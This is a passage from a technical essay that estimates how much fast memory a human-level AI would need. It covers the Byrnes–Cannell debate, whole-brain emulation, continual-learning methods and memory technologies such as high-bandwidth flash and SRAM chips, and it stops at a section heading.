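Byrnes also doubted that a mind reads everything it knows for every thought. Suppose a man sees nothing special in a painting until a friend mentions a silly drawing she once made of him, and he notices at once that the two look alike. If his brain had compared the painting with every memory he has, he would not have needed the hint. Byrnes concluded that most memories stay inactive until a current thought triggers them, so a machine might need even less bandwidth than his estimate suggests.

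### From 10 GB to 100 GB

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his upper limit to about 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At one megabyte per book, that is 9 GB of plain text, or about 3 GB if his brain stored whole words instead of letters. Peek also memorised telephone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have remembered what the pages looked like.

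The new figure of 100 GB does not fit on an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. Holding it would take five cards, and one card's bandwidth would be enough to read 100 GB only ten times a second. The illustrative chip could hold almost three times that much and read 100 GB 160 times a second, but chips like it are used in data centres.

Byrnes nevertheless kept his 75%, saying in a footnote that he already had "a bunch of wiggle room" on the amount of memory. He had little room on capacity, though, since his original argument assumed a chip with 16 GB. A better defence is that dormant memories could be stored off the card. Two ordinary DRAM modules in the same PC would hold 128 GB and deliver about 100 GB per second. The card could keep the active memories, up to a quarter of the total, and fetch others when needed. Fetching one gigabyte would take at least 10 milliseconds, which is quick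 compared with the second or so that people take to recall something. But the software would have to identify which memories to fetch without searching them all, and nobody has shown how a human-level machine would do that.

Peek's case may also be less important than the correction makes it seem, because his memory is evidence of how much a brain can hold, and human-level work may require much less. A scientist does not need to know telephone books by heart, and the reader who brought Peek up added that, until later in life, Peek drew few connections between the things he had read.

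Byrnes made a second correction in the same footnote. He had come to think that a brain needs far more storage capacity than its useful knowledge would fill, because it tracks a huge number of tentative hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. He guessed that these hypotheses matter for fewer than 1% of the signals that cross synapses. For the rest, a machine could consult a much smaller, compressed store of what it actually believes. He gave no evidence for the 1%. His main doubts included the possibility that his whole memory argument was confused and that human-level AI needs 10 to 100 TB.

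### Cannell's case for counting synapses

In a brain, the synapse that stores a connection's strength also does the calculation with it. A GPU has to fetch the strength from memory first, and Cannell noted that GPUs of about 2022 could do roughly 1,000 operations in the time they took to fetch one byte. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he agreed that about 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that the brain probably holds much less than 10^14 bytes of information. But he argued that a GPU running a single brain-sized network would have to fetch about one byte per signal, or 10^14 bytes per second, which would take the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

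Cannell did not think compression could avoid this, because compressed data takes more computation to use. For example, a small neural network can encode a three-dimensional scene, but a program has to run the whole network to look up a single point. A large table of points takes far more memory but gives the answer in a few steps. He thought the brain uses a large, fast version of the circuits for language, while a language model uses a compact version that takes more computation.

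Byrnes replied that the brain should then get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. But he estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 operations. If the whole cortex does 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of it would do 3 × 10^12 in 0.3 seconds. If each of these amounts to roughly one thought, GPT-3 uses a tenth as many operations per thought as the brain.

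His figure for GPT-3 is too low. At six operations per weight for the two passes, GPT-3 needs about 10^12 operations, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. Cannell put GPT-3 at 8 × 10^11 operations and the language areas at between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12, and concluded that they are about equal. One token per 0.3 seconds is close to the speed of speech, so the comparison is reasonable for language, but too rough to establish a threefold difference.

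Rough equality still weakens Cannell's argument about compression, since the brain's much larger store should save it a lot of calculation. He explained the result by saying that the brain uses its extra synapses to learn from far less text than GPT-3 needed. If so, the large store may matter more for training a mind than for running one.

Cannell also found it implausible that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much linguistic knowledge as a person, because people are more capable. Byrnes answered that people excel at working out how to do things they have never done before, which he attributed mostly to how they learn and only slightly to how much they have stored. His explanation is plausible, but it does not support the factor of 100 either.

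Cannell's figure of 1,000 GPUs does not directly conflict with Byrnes's single PC, because Cannell's is for training a mind and Byrnes's is for running a trained one. At 80 GB each, 1,000 GPUs have 80 TB, or slightly less than one byte per synapse. A computer engineer in the same discussion estimated 960 GPUs, at a cost of about $50 million, assuming 68 billion nerve cells with 1,000 connections each. Cannell expects the cost per mind to be much lower, because the GPUs that hold one brain-sized network could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, just as one chip serves a batch of users.

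Nothing known about human memory rules out a human-level mind on one PC. But a 75% chance also depends on researchers finding a very compact algorithm within three years of the first success, and there is little evidence that they will. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 1.34 TB, over ten times Byrnes's larger figure, yet the model is still far less capable than von Neumann. Cannell's arguments apply to a machine that stores one number per synapse. DeepSeek-V3 has less than a hundredth as many weights as a brain has synapses, so at least useful language ability does not require a brain-sized network.

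### One byte per synapse

If a human-level machine needed one stored number for each of 10^14 synapses, it would have to hold 100 TB. The table shows how many of the illustrative chips would be needed to meet each requirement separately.

| Requirement | Amount | Illustrative chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one byte per synapse | 100 TB | about 350 |
| Read every byte once a second, in order | 100 TB/s | about 6 |
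| Make 10^14 scattered reads a second, 32 bytes each | 3,200 TB/s | 200 |
| Do 1 to 100 operations per signal | 10^14 to 10^16 operations/s | 1 or fewer |

Scattered reads are inefficient because memory delivers data in blocks. If the smallest block is 32 bytes and the program needs only one of them, the other 31 are wasted. The table is based on an assumed average of one signal per second at each synapse. Byrnes prefers a rate of 0.1 per second, at which the scattered reads would need only 20 chips.

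Software can avoid much of this waste by storing all of a nerve cell's outgoing synapses next to each other. When the cell fires, the chip reads about 1,000 neighbouring bytes at once. But the signals still have to reach 1,000 different cells, many of them on other chips, so some of the scattered traffic shifts from memory reads to memory writes and the links between chips.

Capacity is the largest requirement in this example. The 350 chips would fill about five of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, and their HBM alone would cost $2.4 to $4.4 million at the prices TrendForce forecast for 2027. Together, the chips could read all 100 TB in 18 milliseconds, or use 57% of their bandwidth to make the scattered reads. Their arithmetic units would be at least 350 times as fast as needed.

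One byte per synapse is also a low estimate, because the machine has to store which cells each synapse connects. Four more bytes for an address would raise the total to 500 TB, or about 1,700 chips. The program could instead store the synapses as a complete grid, with zeros where cells have no connection, which suits the way GPUs do arithmetic. Cannell estimated that such a grid would have at least ten entries per synapse. At one byte per entry, it would fill about 3,500 chips, while the 10^17 operations per second that he calculated would need only ten. Training would require more memory in either case. The Adam optimiser needs 16 bytes per weight, so the 10^14 synapse strengths alone would take up 1,600 TB.

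### Copying a whole brain

A brain emulation needs even more memory, because it copies the workings of a particular brain instead of only its abilities. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the memory and arithmetic needed for emulations at different levels of detail. The table gives their memory figures and converts both estimates to illustrative chips. The last column shows how many chips are needed to read the entire memory at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 100 time steps per second for the first row, 1,000 for the second and 10,000 for the others.

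| What the emulation tracks | Memory | Chips to hold it | Chips for arithmetic | Chips to read it at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of nerve cells | 50 TB | 170 | 0.1 | 310 |
| Single nerve cells and their connections | 8,000 TB | 28,000 | 100 | 500,000 |
| Electrical state of each part of a cell | 10,000 TB | 35,000 | 1 million | 6 million |
| Chemicals in each part of a cell | 1 million TB | 3.5 million | 1 billion | 600 million |

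Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, about ten times the usual estimate for synapses. With 10^14 connections, an emulation at the level of single cells would need 800 TB, or the memory of 2,800 chips.

They expected large computers to have enough working memory in the foreseeable future and considered speed the more serious problem. For the two most detailed levels, arithmetic does need far more chips than memory capacity does. But their tables leave out the traffic between memory and processor, and in the first three rows that traffic needs the most chips. An emulation can reduce this traffic by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives.

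Memory also got cheaper more slowly than they expected. They projected that $1 million would buy 8,000 TB in 2019, or about 13 cents per GB. In 2026, ordinary DRAM costs about $10 per GB, so the same amount would cost $80 million. The shortage accounts for only a little more than a threefold rise in price.

Expert opinion had shifted by 2025, when *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) named memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, ahead of processing power. The report compared Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, and found that arithmetic speed had grown about 42,400-fold but memory capacity only 540-fold.

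El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes (PB) of HBM, which is 54 times what storing one byte per synapse would need but less than the 8 PB that Sandberg and Bostrom calculated for an emulation at the level of single cells. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the original size of xAI's Colossus, has 8 PB. A 2026 cluster of 100,000 chips with 288 GB each would have 28.8 PB, nearly three times what an emulation of each cell's electrical state would need. An emulation that tracked the chemicals would need the memory of 35 such clusters.

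Researchers have already run simplified simulations at about this scale. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion nerve cells and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Memory size determined how many cells each GPU could hold. With cells firing seven times a second on average, the model took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

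At that speed, each GPU handled about 370 million synaptic signals per second. Even at 32 bytes per signal, that is only 12 GB per second, around 1% of what a GPU of the time could read. Most of the delay therefore probably came from something other than reading memory, such as communication between GPUs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), on a model of the same size, attributes the limit to memory bandwidth, communication bandwidth and memory size, and says that computation is not the bottleneck.

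*CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, the number in the example above, on the LineShine supercomputer. This human-sized model has 3.4 billion synapses per GPU. The paper also mentions a much more detailed simulation of the mouse cortex, which had only 26 billion synapses but ran on 145,728 computers, or about 180,000 synapses per computer. The level of detail can therefore affect how much hardware a simulation needs far more than the size of the brain does.

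None of these simulations thinks like a person. The human-sized model of 2022 and 2023 took its large-scale wiring from brain scans, which cannot show individual synapses. A true copy would require a map of every connection, and storing the images for that map is a separate problem. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the images can reach an exabyte (1,000 PB) even for a small mammal's brain. However, the images can stay on cheap, slow storage, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that physical scanning will be a tighter limit than storing or processing the data.

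Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain with five electrical compartments per cell would require close to the memory capacity of a cluster like Colossus. They caution that a faithful emulation might need hundreds of compartments per cell, which would increase the memory requirement proportionally. Their estimate also leaves out lasting changes in synapse strength, so a brain emulated this way could not form new memories.

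## Does learning from experience need more fast memory?

People keep learning on the job, but most deployed language models have fixed weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that developers may collect feedback and train a new version, but the model doesn't learn while it talks to users. A machine that has to do a person's job for a year needs some form of lasting memory.

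### How do researchers test for lasting memory?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. One of these is long-term memory storage, with 4 points for linking unrelated things, such as faces and names, 3 for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and 3 for exact recall.

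The tester shows the AI some material, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then asks about the material in a new session. The AI can't use external tools such as internet search. In one test, it reads a 3,000-word story and later answers questions about the plot and characters. In another, it has to recall a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. In others, it learns a cipher or a user's rules for signing emails.

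GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% for long-term memory storage, although their total scores were 27% and 57%. The rules made this almost inevitable, because a model with fixed weights begins every session in the same state and, without notes, can't remember anything from earlier ones. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the zero is just a result of switching off the tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately tested models without files. They regard long contexts and searchable databases as "capability contortions", in which a model's strengths hide a weakness, and they doubt that long contexts can work for tasks that build on weeks of experience. Excluding files makes sense for comparing a model's abilities with a person's. But an employer would hardly care whether an AI worker's memory was in its weights or in a file, and a score of zero without files doesn't show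 how well files work.

As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd predicted that the newer GPT-5.4 would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, if it ran inside a program that let it work as an agent. However, such a program may rely on the kind of tools that the test forbids.

### Context, notes and weights

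A model can store what it learns in its context, in external files or in its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, calls updating the weights the classical approach and notes that recent methods increasingly depart from it.

Keeping everything in the context takes the most fast memory. Suppose a worker hears speech for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, at 10,000 words an hour. That is 20 million words a year, or about 27 million tokens. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, the KV cache for that year would take up 4.4 TB and fill 16 of the illustrative chips for one worker. The same words take up about 120 MB as plain text.

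Notes and databases take advantage of that difference. The text can stay on cheap storage, and the model looks up only what it needs. Retrieving 1,000 tokens means reading a few kilobytes from storage. The chip needs about 0.02 seconds at peak speed to process them with the 100-billion-weight model, and they add 164 MB to the KV cache. Ma and Patterson count retrieval among the trends that increase the demand for memory, but they also note that flash can hold slowly changing document collections.

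Notes can greatly improve a model's performance without any change to its weights, but how much they help depends on what they contain. *Learning on the Job* (2026) used 97 tasks to test agents with fixed weights and a store of notes. The language model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes from experience and 17.0% with notes from instruction. Of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes, it solved 5 with the notes from experience and 22 with those from instruction. The notes from experience were more dependable, though. The model retained 88% of the solutions it had found with them, compared with 65% for the notes from instruction. Its success rate rose to 28.9% when it read notes that Anthropic's Sonnet model had built up.

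Still, a model that relies on notes has to find the right one, and some skills are hard to put into words. Weights can store such skills, and they can store information compactly. LoRA, a popular method, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At two bytes each, 500 million extra weights take up 1 GB. Researchers have measured a capacity of 2 bits per weight for such add-ons, so these could store 125 MB of information. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day and retains 2 bits per second, the rate Landauer found, would take 24 years to learn that much. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, it would take about five years.

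The same gigabyte would hold the KV cache for only 27 minutes of speech. This comparison favors weights somewhat, because the cache stores every word, while the human learning rates include only what people retain or use and omit much of perception and physical skill. Still, it suggests that years of experience need not take up much fast memory.

### What would personal weights cost?

If a model learns by updating its weights, users may no longer be able to share them. The earlier decoding formula shows the resulting penalty on the illustrative chip for a model with 100 GB of weights and a 5 GB KV cache per user.

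| Arrangement | Users | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 20 | 200 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 | 1,600 |
| Shared model with a 1 GB add-on per user | 20 | 220 GB | 13.8 ms | 73 | about 1,450 |
| Separate weights for each user | 2 | 210 GB | 13.1 ms | 76 | about 152 |

With separate weights, each user needs 105 GB, so only two fit on the chip. They get answers about as fast as before, but each token costs more than ten times as much because two users share the chip instead of twenty. Small add-ons reduce total output by only 9%, and twenty users still fit as long as each add-on is at most 4.4 GB.

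Weights for inactive users can stay on cheaper storage. A million users would need 100 PB if each had a separate set of weights, or 1 PB if each had an add-on. When a user returns, loading from a flash card that reads 4 GB per second would take 25 seconds for a full set of weights and a quarter of a second for an add-on.

Learning takes more memory but little time. With Adam's 16 bytes per weight, updating all 100 billion weights would take 1.6 TB, or six chips, plus room for intermediate results. Training a 1 GB add-on instead would need only 8 GB on top of the shared weights. One chip running at its peak arithmetic speed could train on a working day's 107,000 tokens in about 6.4 seconds. Training on 64 rewordings of everything the worker heard would still take only about seven minutes, so several users could take turns on the same training hardware overnight.

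Full separate weights reduce throughput tenfold only if each person needs their own set. If a law firm trained one model on its own cases, 20 of its lawyers or AI agents could share those weights and get the full 1,600 tokens per second.

### Can a model learn without overwriting?

When a developer trains a finished model on new material, the model often loses some of its abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. New learning can damage old knowledge because both use the same weights, as with synapses in the brain. Mixing old training data into the new can prevent some of the loss, but the amount of old data to repeat keeps growing.

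In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to limit each change to a few weights. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both learned in training. For each token, the layer finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and combines their values.

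To teach the model a fact, the software counts which slots it uses while reading that fact and gives each slot a score:

score = (share of slot reads that go to this slot) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Here B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and b is the number of those that also use the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches. A slot used in all of them scores zero. It probably does something general, such as helping with grammar. The software then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

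The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with the memory slots. With the slots, it learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods. Training every slot the model used, instead of only the top 500, still caused forgetting, so avoiding it depends on the choice of slots as well as the table. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added similar tables to models already trained without them, and found that these models also learned quickly and forgot little.

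This design needs capacity but very little bandwidth. By the team's count, the layer uses about 33,000 numbers from the table per token, compared with 50 million for the part it replaced. Ordinary DRAM could deliver those 33,000 numbers in a few microseconds. But storing facts in the table could take a lot of space. If each of the 1,000 facts changed a different set of 500 slots, one user's changes would take up about 1 GB.

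Another approach changes what the model trains on. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with an expert's answer, and the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training then shifts its probabilities towards the teacher's. In effect, each token earns a reward of

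log(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

Because the student practises on its own writing, it should not have to change as much of what it already does. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when it saw the expert's answer. On a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the teacher was about half as far from the original model as a model trained by ordinary imitation was (0.68 against 1.26). When trained on three tasks in sequence, the self-taught model learned each one and kept the others, while the model trained by imitation got worse at each task as soon as it began the next. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between the two methods on a single task, so the advantage of self-teaching seems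 to be that the model retains more of what it has already learned.

Self-teaching is slow, however, because the student has to write its answers. Writing long texts takes the illustrative chip about eight times as long as training on them.

*Nested Learning* (2025) describes Hope, a design with a chain of blocks that update their weights at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to recent text, and slower ones preserve older knowledge that the fast ones may lose. The researchers converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models sorted texts into a growing number of categories more accurately than the same Llama models learning only from examples in their context.

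However, compression can make it harder for a model to retrieve specific details. In a separate test on 16,000-token texts, a model with an ordinary KV cache scored 61.4 at finding one entry among many similar ones, while Hope scored 14.8. A version of Hope with full attention to the text, which needs an ordinary cache, scored 60.8. *Nested Learning* also notes that what a model learns by updating weights during a conversation is lost when the context ends, unless the design transfers it to slower weights.

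### No method works for every kind of change

The broadest comparison is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-teaching was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels.

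Self-teaching did much worse when facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, taught the model 500 changed facts at a time, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. With self-teaching, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first update to 0.15 after the third. The best method for changing weights in this experiment was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which improved the score on changed facts by an average of 1.6 points. But GRPO got worse in another experiment, which had the model predict share prices from company reports and gave feedback that was mostly noise.

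Experience did help on longer tasks in a copy of Gmail. Each step in these tasks depended on the one before, as in creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A file of advice from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model failed every task of three or more steps until it trained on a stronger model's successful attempts, after which it completed 40% of three-step tasks and 6.7% of ten-step tasks. Larger models could change the ranking of methods, but these results suggest that a human-level worker would need to combine several.

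### Is hardware or method the obstacle?

The experiments suggest that the main obstacle to learning from experience is the training method. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model that Lin and colleagues used could hold about 4.7 billion bits. Even at a generous 1,000 bits per fact, the 1,000 trivia facts would take up only 0.02% of that, so lack of room can't explain why ordinary training wiped out most of the model's score on other questions. Larger models may not fix this, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow.

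Developers could also avoid much of the hardware cost by putting general lessons into a shared model and private details into notes or small add-ons. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that extracts reusable lessons from a model's work with users and trains them into its weights. If such methods become reliable, they could run on today's chips at almost the present cost. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, and that AGI could therefore arrive sooner.

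People who work on continual learning disagree about how hard it is. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. None of the experiments above achieves that, though most used small models. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought continual learning would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, and considered it the most uncertain remaining gap. Testing is another obstacle, and neither hardware nor a better algorithm removes it. Developers test a model before they release it, and a model that keeps learning may no longer behave like the one they tested.

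Hardware would matter much more if researchers found no good way to update weights. A developer could then try to keep a worker's whole year of experience in the context. The 4.4 TB of HBM needed to hold it would cost roughly $105,000 to $190,000 at the prices forecast for 2027, excluding processors. A company might pay that for a very valuable worker, but the cache would grow every year. The model would also have to make good use of 27 million tokens, 27 times the maximum context of Claude Fable 5.2, and adding memory alone would not give it that ability.

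## Can engineering or better algorithms close the gap?

Engineers can add memory, speed it up or move it closer to the arithmetic units, and developers can design models that need less of it. Few of these changes improve capacity, bandwidth and latency at once, and several improve one but worsen another.

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a stack of flash dies placed beside the processor, as HBM is. A single read from flash is slow, but each die has dozens of sections, called planes, that can read at the same time. With hundreds of planes reading at once, a stack can deliver data as fast as HBM if the processor requests it early enough. Ma and Patterson compare HBF and HBM with an ordinary flash card.

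| | HBF stack | HBM4 stack | Flash card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB | 4,096 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s | 4 GB/s |
| Power | under 80 W | 40 W | 50 W |
| Read latency | thousands of nanoseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | tens of thousands of nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes | 4,096 bytes |
| Tolerance for writing | low | high | low |

HBF eases the limit on capacity but adds no bandwidth. Reading a full stack takes 0.31 seconds, so a dense model that filled it could generate only about three tokens per second, because it must read every weight for each token. A mixture of experts suits HBF better because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

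Writing data wears out flash, and a KV cache requires a lot of writing. At peak speed, the illustrative chip could process 50,000 prompt tokens per second with the 100-billion-weight model. At 164,000 bytes per token, the KV cache would fill a 512 GB stack in about a minute. Ma and Patterson would therefore use HBF only for data that rarely changes, such as weights and large document collections.

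Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *HBF Sucks?*, simulated storing reusable KV caches in HBF instead of on solid-state drives. When they replayed four two-hour records of real requests to Qwen models, average response times were 2 to 5.5 times as long with HBF. Making the flash 3.75 times faster changed response times by less than 1%. The main cause of the slowdown was that the flash took the place of HBM beside the processor, which cut each GPU's fast memory and bandwidth by about half. Writes also outnumbered reads in all four records. In a separate heat model, the stack reached its temperature limit well below its peak bandwidth.

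In *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about using flash for both reading and writing. They found that this could allow larger batches and fewer GPUs, but only if flash's endurance improved significantly. *FlashAccel* (2026) suggests that flash could last up to 50 times as long if it had to keep data for less time. Such flash would suit a KV cache, since most users who return to a conversation do so within minutes.

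Even reads gradually disturb neighbouring data, so the stack has to rewrite each block from time to time. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at roughly 100,000 to a million reads per block before a rewrite, which takes 55 milliseconds. A block has 1,024 pages, so a chip that read the whole stack continuously would reach 100,000 reads per block in about half a minute. Rewriting all 256 blocks of a plane would then take 14 seconds. The paper's design gives each die a spare plane so that it can rewrite blocks without interrupting the model. In simulation, the design needed about a third as many GPU packages as an HBM-only system to generate a token every 50 milliseconds.

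The large minimum read is easier to handle. GPUs multiply matrices in small tiles, and one row of a tile may occupy only 128 bytes, so a 4,096-byte read fetches 32 times as much as the chip needs. Ju and colleagues found in simulation that this waste could slow part of a model 11-fold. When they stored each small rectangle of weights together and fetched data ahead of time, whole models ran within 10% of their speed with HBM.

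Whether HBF saves money depends on how many GPUs it replaces. An, Li and Du (2026), in *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?*, calculate the highest price at which it pays:

break-even price of a stack, in GPUs = (GPUs needed without HBF − GPUs needed with HBF) / number of stacks

In one simulation by An and colleagues, Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, needed 16 GPUs without high-bandwidth flash (HBF), or two GPUs with eight HBF stacks. HBF would save money there as long as a stack cost less than 1.75 GPUs. It reduced the number of GPUs in 98 of 468 comparisons, and in 63 of those it would still save money if a stack cost half as much as a GPU. The savings came mostly from short chats and from sessions that users paused and resumed. HBF saved no GPUs in any of the 108 comparisons where models worked with tools, which is closer to what a human-level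 worker would do. The savings were also sensitive to the simulation's assumptions, and only two of the 14 that An and colleagues rechecked held under all nine sets of assumptions.

One of their results is relevant to Byrnes's gaming PC. With HBF added, a single GPU like the RTX 4090 could run DeepSeek-V3 for one user at five tokens per second or more, a little faster than people speak.

Nobody can buy HBF yet. Sandisk, which first proposed it, finished designing its first die in August 2026 and plans product samples for 2027, according to StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die*. A year earlier, Sandisk had aimed for samples in late 2026. TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) puts mass production in 2028. The first common specification, which Sandisk (2026) published with SK Hynix, allows stacks with bandwidths from 0.4 to 3.0 TB/s (TrendForce,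 2026), so the slowest would have a quarter of the bandwidth in Ma and Patterson's table. Patterson has since joined the HBF consortium's advisory group, which is a reason to give his optimism a little less weight.

### Moving the arithmetic to the memory

Designers can also shorten the distance data travels. Processing in memory puts small arithmetic units on the DRAM die itself, while processing near memory puts them on a separate die close by. Both ease the bandwidth limit and save energy. Ma and Patterson compare them as follows.

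| | Processing in memory | Processing near memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, compared with standard memory | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times |
| Largest piece of a model that one unit can work on | 32 to 64 MB | 16 to 32 GB |
| Memory per area of silicon | lower, because logic takes up space | unchanged |
| Arithmetic units | slower and less efficient | normal |

To use processing in memory, programmers would have to split a 100 GB model into at least 1,500 pieces that rarely exchange data. Processing near memory would require only four to seven pieces. Samsung and SK Hynix have built chips that process data in memory, but Ma and Patterson consider them too hard to program for language models in data centres. The chips are better suited to phones, which run smaller models for one user at a time.

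Stacking memory directly on logic is one form of processing near memory. The connections run vertically through the whole area of the die, so the length of its edge no longer limits bandwidth. The simplest version adds arithmetic units to the base die of an HBM stack, which keeps HBM's bandwidth and cuts power two- to threefold. A custom stack can have more vertical connections and therefore more bandwidth. Heat is the main problem, because a stack has less surface to cool. Designers can limit the heat by running the arithmetic units slowly, which has little effect on decoding speed because decoding needs so few operations per byte.

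*RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) gets around the shoreline problem by replacing one large processor die with many small ones. For the same total area, its Reasoning Processing Unit has about 600 millimetres of edge for memory connections, against 60 on the H100. The paper also proposes a version of HBM with much less capacity, so that each stack can be read in full more often. An HBM3E stack with 1,280 GB/s of bandwidth and 48 GB of capacity allows 27 full reads per second. To generate 1,000 tokens per second, a company would have to spread the model over so many stacks that it filled only 2.7% of each. The proposed stacks hold 768 MB and allow over 300 full reads per second. They would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte, but provide about five times the bandwidth per dollar.

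In simulation, this design generated tokens for a single user of Llama 3 405B with 45 times lower latency than four H100s with the same power rating. Nobody has built the processor or its memory. Some of the gain may come from poor use of the GPUs, since the H100s in a related test used only 32% of their memory bandwidth. With smaller Llama models and larger batches, the advantage fell to 15 to 20 times.

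Brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips store connection strengths right next to many small processing units, which exchange brief signals as nerve cells do. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial nerve cells and 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain. Patel and Singh conclude that such chips are promising but not ready for production use with the largest models.

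### Chips that rely on SRAM

SRAM offers far more bandwidth than HBM but very little capacity. NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip holds 500 MB and reads it at 150 TB/s, about seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin chip, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. A rack of 256 of these chips holds 128 GB, enough for the model with 100 GB of weights plus five of its 5 GB caches. DeepSeek-V3 would need six racks even at one byte per weight. Each chip can read all its memory in about 3 microseconds, so communication delays between chips are likely to matter more than memory bandwidth.

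Adiletta and colleagues compared published speeds for Llama 3 70B on earlier systems with their own simulation. All of these systems used speculative decoding.

| System | Main memory | Rated power | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200, one chip | HBM3E | 0.7 kW | 134 |
| Groq, about 500 chips | SRAM | 100 kW | 1,678 |
| Cerebras, four wafers | SRAM | 136 kW | 2,148 |
| Reasoning Processing Unit (simulated) | small HBM stacks | 1.8 kW | 4,423 |

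The SRAM systems were 13 to 16 times as fast as the H200 but had 140 to 190 times its power rating. They can serve other users at the same time, so the energy per token need not be that much higher.

GPUs are good at prefill (reading the prompt) but only "so-so" at decoding (writing the answer), according to ServeTheHome (2026), so companies now pair them with SRAM chips that do the decoding. Cerebras put such a system into service in November 2026 and reports five times as many tokens per megawatt as before at the same speed (Talpade, 2026, *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*). Cerebras had already served OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* gives a speed of 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens. These are mostly company figures, but they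 show that decoding speed now depends partly on how much customers will pay.

### Pooled memory

A data centre can also let many processors share a large pool of slower memory. Li and colleagues describe Mooncake, which keeps KV caches in ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives spread across a network. The network links are too slow for caches that a chip has to reread for every token, but fast enough for caches from paused conversations.

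Suppose a user returns to a 30,000-token conversation with a 5 GB cache. Loading the cache takes about 0.09 seconds at 55 GB/s, the speed of the slowest drive setup that Li and colleagues modelled. The illustrative chip takes 0.6 seconds to process the text again with the 100-billion-weight model. Pooling therefore eases the limit on capacity and saves arithmetic, but only when users come back. Reuse ranged from 6% to 47% in the four records of real requests.

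### Fewer bits per weight

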